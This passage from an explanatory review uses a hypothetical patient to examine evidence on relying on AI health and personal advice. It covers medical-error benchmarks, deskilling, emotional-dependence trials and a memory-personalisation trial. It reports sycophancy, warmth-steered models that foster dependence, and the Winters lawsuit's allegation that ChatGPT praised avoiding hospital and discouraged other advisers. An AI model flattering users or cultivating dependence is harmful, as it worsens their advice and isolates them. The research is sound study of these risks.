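Ruth's reliance could be reasonable if the agent is good enough, and current models are much better than GPT-3. The most detailed recent evidence comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since updated with tests from mid-2026. The researchers took 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and changed details that could identify the patients. Specialists rated more than 4,000 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each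 would do. The researchers compared the models' recommendations with these ratings.

Twenty general models and four specialised clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the model failed to recommend something important. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every model was safer than no advice.

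Omissions are particularly hard for a patient to notice. If the agent recommends the wrong drug, Ruth might look up the drug, but she cannot look up an option the agent leaves out, such as the injections in September.

The omission figure probably overstates the danger somewhat. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. Many omissions also involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might arrange anyway, though a patient acting alone would be less likely to.

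NOHARM covers doctors' questions about difficult outpatient cases in ten specialties. It does not cover rheumatology or questions from patients. Patients ask vaguer questions, leave things out, and may not understand the answer, but many of their questions are easier. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation closer to Ruth's situation, in which between 5% and 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions were unsafe. Even at the lower rate, an agent that answers several questions a week would give its user multiple unsafe answers a year, though many would do no harm.

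For personal problems, the standard of comparison is lower. In the two studies in *When AI Gives Advice*, which had 210 participants, experts ranked AI answers above the most popular Reddit replies overall, and for effectiveness and warmth. They preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, even though GPT-5 is newer. A popular Reddit comment is a much lower standard than advice from a counsellor who knows the person.

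Most tests of AI financial advice estimate what would happen to someone who followed it. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, the economist Taha Choukhmane found that following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving, spending and investing that standard economic models recommend. The advice was weaker on adjusting spending after income changes, rebalancing investments, and deciding how fast to draw down savings in retirement. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes simulations in which many simulated people who followed AI advice retired with more than $1 million, whereas about 40% of the real people who wrote the questions put to the AI had less than $10,000 in savings.

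That contrast depends as much on whether people follow the advice as on how good it is. A simulated saver never has a bad month or changes her mind, while most real people already know they should save more than they do. Still, the simulations suggest that many people would gain by relying on AI more, at least for general principles. The advice is weakest on decisions that depend most on a person's circumstances, which are the ones a specialist agent is supposed to help with.

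### When people rely too little

People also lose out when they rely too little on AI advice, and they lose more as the models improve. Wu and colleagues gave 101 American physicians six cases each and let them use GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, for some of the cases. The physicians wrote better plans with AI than without it, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Some barely used the assistant, and those who did use it exchanged an average of 1.8 rounds of messages with it. They often left out its good recommendations. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's.

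So the physicians had a low value of *a* in the formula above. They may have had sensible reasons, since a busy doctor leaves out what seems obvious and is responsible for the plan. But the study shows that experts do not automatically get the full benefit of a good adviser. The British participants in Bean and colleagues' study also failed to use many correct suggestions, and they had far less knowledge to help them judge the advice.

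People therefore seem to follow good and bad advice at similar rates because they cannot easily tell which is which. This explanation fits the evidence better than a general tendency to trust AI too much. The behaviour looks like over-reliance when the model is weak, and can look like under-reliance when it is strong. Ruth would have under-relied on the agent if she had ignored its suggestion of an early blood test in July. A general warning to be sceptical would make her less likely to follow both the good advice in July and the bad advice in September.

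### Winters v. OpenAI

On July 22, 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his unproven allegations.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024 for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. In October he asked about numbness in his thigh, and the answer included a warning to consult a healthcare provider. The complaint alleges that by February 2025 ChatGPT was interpreting his prostate test without such a warning and offering him a treatment plan. Warnings became rarer as he used it more. He uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, and ChatGPT saved memories about him, including one about his trust in God.

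The man, whose wife is a registered nurse, had several dizzy spells in June 2025, one of which forced him to stop mid-sermon. Emergency staff found him stable. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to keep resting in a recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave". On July 13 he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs, which his doctors attributed to lack of movement.

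An OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, Quartz (2026) reported. Winters wants damages, tighter limits on what ChatGPT can say about diagnosis and treatment, and a suspension of ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators have reviewed it.

Some details in the complaint make the cause less certain. Winters's doctors thought smaller clots might already have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, the illness began before ChatGPT encouraged him to rest, and the advice may have done harm mainly by delaying the diagnosis. He also felt faint whenever he moved around, so he might have stayed in the recliner anyway. ChatGPT did mention a neurologist and a "skilled provider" at points. His lawyers also selected the messages that appear in the complaint.

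If the messages are accurate, though, the case is closer to Ruth's than any of the experiments are. Winters used a general chatbot, but it was his main source of medical advice for over a year, with uploaded records and saved memories. He also had other advisers who disagreed with ChatGPT, which the experiments suggest people need, but the complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him reasons to discount them. One case can't show how often this happens, and people whom ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor in time have no reason to sue.

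Other suits make similar claims. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman who took epilepsy medication. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit over advice about a man's mental health treatment. Like Ruth's decision in September, the epilepsy case involves changing a prescribed dose without involving the prescriber.

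### Losing the ability to check

Long reliance could also make a user worse at catching mistakes. At first she checks the agent's answers against another source. Most are right, so checking starts to feel like a waste of time and she does it less. She then finds fewer errors, which makes the agent look even more reliable. She also gets less practice at working things out for herself.

In the example with 100 questions, suppose Ruth's own score falls from 60 to 50 while the agent's stays at 80. As long as the agent works well and she always follows it, she still scores 80 and doesn't notice the decline. But she could now correct only 10 of the 20 questions it gets wrong, down from 12, and she would score only 50 if the service went down.

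*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that professionals lose skills. It covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

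A drop of a fifth in three months is surprisingly large for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload between the two periods may have contributed to the drop. It also can't separate a loss of skill from a loss of attention. A doctor who is used to a machine that highlights growths may look less carefully when it is off, and might recover quickly.

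Two randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, but they measure how well people learn a new skill, not whether they lose an old one. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI. They did not realise that they had learned less. A second group, whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, scored 127% higher in practice than students without AI and about the same on the exam.

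In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and did not finish significantly faster. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score much higher than those who let it write the code. These subgroups were small, and the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway.

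None of this research follows patients or clients, and most of them never had the skill that the doctors in Poland seem to have lost. Ruth, for example, could not judge a dose of methotrexate in January either. She could lose more ordinary things, such as the habit of ringing the nurse, or her own sense of what a flare feels like before the agent interprets it. But a year of explanations about liver values may also teach her more than three short appointments would. The experiments suggest that this depends on how she uses the agent. She may get better at spotting a bad answer if she reads its reasons and asks about them, but probably not if she only wants to know whether to take the tablet.

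## How does emotional dependence develop over weeks and months?

By December Ruth was writing to her health agent on most nights, although she had not started using it for company. Researchers have run several trials, most lasting three to five weeks, to test whether daily conversations with a chatbot lead people towards emotional dependence. A few have followed users for a year. Nearly all of this work concerns general chatbots and companion apps, so it is better evidence of how such a bond can form than of how often it forms with a health or finance agent.

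### From practical questions to emotional support

Many people who get emotional support from AI never went looking for it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to friendship at work, where two people work on a task together and one later mentions something personal. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a tense email may start complaining about the colleague, and a patient preparing questions for her doctor may admit that she is frightened. If the reply is kind, she is more likely to mention her feelings next time. A chatbot also answers when her friends are asleep, and she need not worry about embarrassing herself or being a burden.

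The evidence that practical use leads to companionship is mostly descriptive. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. But everyone in that community had ended up interested in companions, so the analysis can't show how often practical use leads to that interest. Shi and colleagues also report that about 3% of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support, while around a quarter of American users say they have turned to AI for it. Both figures can be true if many people seek emotional support from AI occasionally and few do so often.

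In *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026), 24 people who already used AI for emotional support at least weekly kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews. All 24 mentioned convenience, and one wrote that the AI is "there whenever I'm in trouble". They also came to trust it because its personalised answers made it feel familiar. A health agent with a year of someone's records and conversations should easily feel familiar too, although the study covered only general-purpose products.

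Some people do go to a chatbot looking for support. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, describes many who turned to one when they were lonely or when friends and family weren't giving them enough help. So the same habit can probably develop in at least two ways, and both can apply to one person. Ruth's nightly messages were at first about her joints, but she might not have kept writing if she had felt able to wake her husband.

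People can come to see a chatbot as a companion even when it wasn't designed to be one. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave a new generic chatbot to 110 people who already had AI companions. By the third week, they saw it in much the same way as their own companions. The participants already knew how to treat a chatbot as a companion, so someone who has only ever asked about blood tests might respond differently. But questions about an illness are often frightening from the start, so users may move from practical to personal conversations sooner with a health agent than with a general one.

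### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In the best-known trial of how chatbots affect their users' social lives, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the end they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes other problems.

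In the paper's latest version, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. The March 2025 version had reported several differences, for example that people who used voice became less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. Those results came from adjusting for how long each person talked to the chatbot per day, which is risky because the assigned condition itself changed how long people talked. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day and the expressive voice group 6.16. A person who used text for six minutes was therefore using it more than most of her group, while six minutes was typical for the expressive voice group, so comparing people with equal usage is no longer a fair comparison between random groups.

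In every condition, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use the chatbot more, so something else could have caused both the heavier use and the worse outcomes. If Ruth had taken part and had a flare in the second week, she would have cancelled her plans, felt lonelier, and had more time to type. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day would not account for this, because the flare came later. The cause could also run the other way, since a person who has come to need the chatbot will use it more. Heavy use may still do harm, but the researchers could have found much the same result if it did none.

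The trial also doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because it had no comparison group of people who didn't use one. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day and started near the bottom of the dependence scale, with a mean of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Differences in voice or topic might matter more to someone who talks to an agent for an hour every night.

Shi and colleagues, including two of the trial's researchers, later reported another result from it. Participants had said at the start and end of the trial whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues.

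| Assigned topic | Preference for AI | Preference for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Up 11.6% | Down 10.3% |
| Open-ended | Up 9.5% | Down 5.4% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

This is better evidence of cause than the result about heavy use, because the researchers assigned the topics at random. The non-personal group also talked to ChatGPT every day, so regular use alone doesn't seem to change the preference. The open-ended group best fits the idea of stumbling into emotional support, since the researchers gave the personal group a personal subject each day.

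Shi and colleagues acknowledge that what people say they prefer may not match what they do. After a month of talking to an AI about her feelings, someone also knows more about how good it is at this, and she may reasonably think better of it without seeing less of her friends. This could explain why preferences shifted even though the assigned topic had no significant effect on dependence. If dependence does develop this way, a change in whom a person would rather talk to may be an early step. For Ruth, that step would be preferring to write to the agent even on nights when her husband is awake.

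Flattery may make emotional dependence develop faster. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. By the end of one that lasted three weeks, people who talked to a sycophantic model were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When people could choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. A specialist agent that agrees too readily could therefore give a user worse advice and also make her feel worse about people who sometimes disagree with her.

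### How Kirk and colleagues varied a model's warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the model's manner more directly, in a trial of 2,028 adults in Britain chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. Participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how much relationship-seeking behaviour it showed, such as claiming feelings, telling the user about itself, and expressing investment in the user.

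They did this by changing the numbers inside the model instead of giving it instructions. As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. The researchers collected about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking answer and a more detached answer to the same message. From these they trained a single list of numbers, v, that made the first kind of answer more likely when added to the activations and less likely when subtracted. Then, at one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, they replaced the activations h with

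h + λv

where λ is the dose. They used five doses, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual, at 1 it was at its most relationship-seeking, and at −1 it was cold and formal. An instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can often talk a model out of its instructions by asking it to behave more like a tool. With this method the manner barely changed when simulated users asked for something different.

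The researchers also assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and half to debate British policy. Within each half, some participants used a model that remembered earlier conversations, but this memory made little difference to most outcomes.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking* something, the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a strong urge to play long after it has stopped being much fun. Kirk and colleagues asked whether liking and wanting can also separate when people use relationship-seeking AI.

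After every conversation, people rated how likeable and engaging the model was, on scales from 0 to 100. In the first conversation, they found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking models had slowly fallen and ratings of the others had slowly risen. People never found the relationship-seeking models significantly more helpful.

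The main measure of wanting was *separation distress*. Each Friday, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were finished for the week. Ratings were on average 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. They also rose by about 2 points a week overall, and somewhat faster with the warmer models. Over the same period, participants came to feel less understood by the AI, and this also happened faster with the warmer models.

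Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI altogether. People are likely to be sadder about losing it for good than about a weekend without it, and participants were also losing a paid daily routine. This makes the rise over time harder to interpret, but it doesn't affect the comparison between warm and cool models, since everyone was paid and had to stop.

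At the end of the study, the researchers also told participants that the AI's servers would be shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye for no extra pay, and 44% did. In a separate study where people had only one conversation, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. But averaged over the doses, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cool ones, so some goodbyes may have been ordinary politeness.

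Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because constant displays of emotion from a machine put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model behaved like a model at a dose of 0.28, slightly more than halfway to the peak. Models released since then may be warmer or cooler, and a provider can also change a specialist agent's manner through its instructions.

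Some of the apparent effect of warmth may come from flattery. When the researchers tested the models on standard questions, sycophantic answers rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but its warmer models presumably also agreed with people more. A friendly agent that is willing to disagree might therefore produce less attachment than these results suggest, or a different kind.

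Reliance also depended on the subject of conversation. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, compared with a difference of 2.7 points between warm and cool models. The measure covered whether people wished between sessions that they could talk to the AI about problems, and whether they had used its advice. People would be expected to take less advice from a policy debate. Still, conversations with a health agent are mostly about personal matters whatever its manner, so making it sound more formal might not be enough to prevent attachment.

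### What the 23% and the number 23 mean

Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. This figure is not the share of people who became dependent, because any rise or fall counted, however small. Liking fell for 41.1% of people and wanting rose for 68.2%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both by chance (0.411 × 0.682). The actual figure is lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together.

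The comparison between groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues report it as a *number needed to harm*, a measure from medicine of how many people have to be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without)

For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern in the table, which is all "harm" means here. That is a difference of about 4.3 percentage points, from roughly 21% to 25% of people. Among people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional conversations, there was about one more case for every 11 people than among those who had neither, a difference of about 9 percentage points. The researchers used a one-sided test, and the first result is borderline by the more usual two-sided standard. The second result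 is clearer and closer to how people use companion apps.

The month of conversations did not detectably improve participants' wellbeing. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm model, but the effect shrank over the weeks. By the end, warm and cool models did not differ in their effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People who discussed their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy.

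That small difference may reflect a missed benefit more than any damage. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, those who discussed emotions for a month were no worse off, while those who debated policy were somewhat better off. The researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others. But Luettgau and colleagues found a similar result, with people who sought personal advice from a chatbot ending up no better off than those who chatted about hobbies.

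The pattern of liking an agent less and wanting it more is also harder to interpret when the agent is useful. The participants had no practical need to return to the AI a researcher had assigned them, whereas Ruth does, because her agent helps her manage her illness. She might enjoy its company less each month, as the novelty wears off, and still be sorry to lose that help.

### What happens over a year

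Four or five weeks is a short time to develop emotional dependence. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Their results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

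Lonely people may turn to chatbots, and the chatbots may then make some of them a little lonelier. A single question can pick up a passing mood, while a broader, more stable measure may change too slowly to show a small effect within a year. Surveying people repeatedly helps to establish which came first, but it cannot rule out that something else, such as a divorce, led to both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

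In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. About a year later they surveyed 439 of them again, of whom 108 had stopped using the app. People who had used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship and telling it personal things a year later, even after the researchers accounted for whether companionship had originally been their main purpose. This is some of the better evidence that heavy use can become more emotional, though it comes from an app that encourages emotional use.

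The link with wellbeing is less certain. People who were more involved with the app at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the idea that chatbots displace human company. But they measured all three things in the same survey, so unhappiness may instead have led people to see others less and talk to the chatbot more. How much people had used the app a year earlier did not predict their wellbeing once the researchers accounted for their earlier wellbeing and current use.

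Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a Finnish-led study of nearly 2,000 users of Replika, a companion app. Researchers compared their public Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. Afterwards, their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people who did not use it. The researchers also interviewed 18 users, who often said they had turned to a companion after a bereavement or a break-up. The university calls the study some of the first causal evidence over such a long period. That seems too strong, because matching people on their earlier posts can't remove the effect of a break-up that happened in the same month as the first conversation.

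### What happens when people stop

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that avoids many of these problems by taking AI away from people who already used it. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

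Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks. This is a small effect. A randomly chosen person from that group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time. The group that stopped also met more people in person and felt more supported by others. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations, although the groups' recorded ChatGPT use no longer differed significantly. Mood and general wellbeing did not improve.

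Some participants described asking family or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot, such as how to cook something. This came up in only 7.7% of their written answers, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. But it suggests how a purely practical agent could affect someone's relationships. If Ruth asks the agent about her tablets, she no longer rings the nurse, who might also have asked how she was.

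The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected to become more sociable. About 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and the people most dependent on it would presumably have refused. The trial is therefore stronger evidence about ordinary users than about those at greatest risk.

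People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, while the time they spent on it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. They couldn't assign people to be early users, and early users may differ from later ones in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings from four weeks will hold after four years.

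### How many people become dependent

Findings on how emotional dependence develops depend mostly on what researchers count. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer noted at the time that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

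The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, cites these figures as evidence that some users have, or are at risk of, "pathological" emotional dependence, which it describes in terms of craving, submission and self-deception. OpenAI measured something milder and less certain. Its figure could be too high, because someone can be attached to a chatbot and still have plenty of friends. It could also be too low, because a dependent person's messages may look ordinary, as Ruth's would. A weekly figure also misses people who show signs only in other weeks.

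*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, does not count very long conversations, calling the AI a friend, or extended emotional discussions as dependence, provided that the user has other support and is coping with daily life.

Counts of single behaviours give much higher figures than OpenAI's. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. In 63.2% of the conversations, they found at least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or leaving important judgements to the AI. They found evidence of harm to the user or their relationships in 10.5%, or about 12 conversations. Only 9.8% of users' messages contained one of the overreliance behaviours. People who use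 companion apps and donate their chats are an unusual group, and a specialist agent's users would probably show less overreliance.

Occasional emotional use of AI is common in the general population. Before the British trial by Kirk and colleagues began, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, and they mostly used general assistants. Nguyen and colleagues cite American surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. These figures may be lower largely because the British question covered more kinds of use.

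People may also feel dependent without calling it emotional. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who seemed dependent on AI with others who did not. Very few used chatbots for companionship. The dependent group agreed more that they always needed chatbots to be available, but when asked whether they were emotionally dependent, both groups typically answered 1 on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers still saw emotional effects of ordinary use, including signs of unease when a chatbot was unavailable. Surveys that ask people directly whether they are emotionally dependent may therefore miss some of these effects.

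### Who is most affected

Emotional use is concentrated in a small group. A study of real ChatGPT conversations that accompanied the 28-day trial found no signs of emotional engagement in the vast majority of them, according to MIT Media Lab's summary. Even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small number had many emotional conversations. Averages over all users can therefore hide a large effect on a few people, and none of the trials was designed to study those people.

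Certain traits often accompany dependence and may make it more likely. In the 28-day trial, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it, and people who formed attachments more readily tended to end up lonelier. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But people who wanted social connection were more likely to see it as human-like, and those who did reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. These are associations within the trials, so, like the result about heavy use, they don't establish cause.

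The link with trust matters for specialist agents because people have more reason to trust them. Ruth trusts hers partly because it was right in July. If people become attached more easily to an agent whose advice they trust, a good health agent could create more emotional dependence than a mediocre companion. Nobody has tested this, and the cause could also run the other way, with people trusting an adviser more because they have grown fond of it.

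Attachment to an AI can grow within weeks under the right conditions. In a five-week study at Microsoft, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked 89 people to use a commercial chatbot for emotional or social purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. Perceived attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group. But the researchers had deliberately recruited more lonely people than a normal sample would have, about a quarter of those who started dropped out, and one of the suggested activities was trying to form a deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. The result suggests what can happen when lonely people set out to confide in an AI, but it can't be used to predict what a typical user of a health agent will feel.

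### Evidence of benefit

AI support also helps some people, at least for a while. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which companions reduced loneliness or made users feel heard. Replika users told the Finnish team that they valued having somewhere to open up, and some practised difficult conversations with the agent to make them easier to have with a person, such as a supervisor at work.

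The stronger evidence comes from chatbots built to treat a problem. In randomised trials with teenagers and young adults, AI chatbots have on average reduced mental distress by a small to moderate amount, though results vary widely between chatbots. Psychiatric News (2025) reported promising results from Therabot. Its developers trained it on therapy conversations written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, and tested it on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. Those given Therabot used it with daily prompts for four weeks and could then continue without prompts for another four.

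Therabot is much closer to a specialist agent than Character.AI is, since it has one purpose and experts designed it. The people in the Therabot trial also had symptoms that could improve. Most of the adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues did not, which may be why general conversation did so little for their wellbeing. But eight weeks is too short to tell whether people can stop using an agent like Therabot once they are better, as they would be expected to stop seeing a human therapist.

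The value of an agent's comfort also depends on what would have happened without it. At three in the morning, Ruth's alternatives are lying awake or waking her husband. If she would have lain awake, the agent may give her some relief with little harm. If she would have woken him, they might have talked about how bad the winter had been, and he might have offered to drive her to the clinic.

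## How much of the effect comes from being remembered?

Between January and December, Ruth's agent learned more about her, and she got used to it. Either change could explain why she stopped checking its answers and began writing to it at night. People often assume that memory matters most, because we tend to like and trust someone who remembers what we said. To test this, researchers have to compare people who use an agent equally often but differ in whether their agent remembers them.

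### The Google DeepMind trial

The most direct test is *Tailored to you*, a trial that Google DeepMind published in September 2026. In it, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The model introduced a topic each day, such as how the person shows affection or a difficult conversation they needed to have.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the control group, the model had no personal information and started afresh every day. In the memory group, it received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. In the survey group, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about personality, values, work and recent life events, which participants in all three groups had completed beforehand. The researchers also instructed the models in both personalised groups to tailor their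 answers without revealing that they had this information.

Both personalised groups agreed much more than the control group that the AI seemed to know them, but all three groups felt about equally close to it. Every day, participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the AI. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day, and neither kind of personalisation significantly changed that rate. Average closeness over the five days was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the survey group. Participants also rated the AI as more competent and more useful as the days went on, and these ratings rose at similar rates in all three groups.

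Repetition may not explain the whole rise. Participants appear to have discussed the topics in the same order, starting with their ideals for a relationship and reaching an old hurt on the fourth day. Talking about an old hurt might make someone feel closer to the AI whichever day it happens. This doesn't affect the comparison between groups, since they all had the same topics.

Contrary to the common assumption, people in the personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the AI's advice after the first conversation, by 0.34 points (memory group) and 0.39 points (survey group) on a seven-point scale. Willingness then rose in every group, fastest in the survey group. The researchers suggest that a model that seems to know someone too soon can feel intrusive. That can't explain the initial result in the memory group, because on the first day its model had no earlier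 conversations to draw on. A likelier cause, as the researchers acknowledge, is the instruction to personalise, which both groups' models had from the start. Such an instruction may also have mattered more than the accompanying information in Jain and colleagues' study of flattery.

### The paperclip test

After the last conversation, participants took a test of over-reliance. They had to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip, and they could open a box with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten suggestions were workable, such as resetting a router. The researchers considered the other ten impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. They offered participants 10 cents for each valid use and another $2 if every use was valid, so copying a bad suggestion could cost them money. In the end, the researchers paid everyone the full bonus.

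The researchers measured over-reliance by how many impossible suggestions a person copied. On average, the memory group copied 0.12 more than the control group, and the survey group copied 0.17 more than the control group. Neither difference was significant.

The memory group also copied 0.48 more of the workable suggestions than the control group. That would mean accepting more good advice without accepting more bad advice, which is an improvement. But this result was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of comparisons they made. The estimate for impossible suggestions is also uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction, so memory could have increased copying of good and bad suggestions by the same amount.

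The test has a bigger weakness as a guide to health advice, because most people can tell that a paperclip won't slice bread, but Ruth can't tell whether it is safe to skip a dose. Everyone also got the same suggestions, which had nothing to do with relationships, so the test measured whether trust carried over from one subject to a very different one. A few of the "impossible" uses are debatable, such as replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised paperclip can do.

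### Telling the agent more, and asking people less

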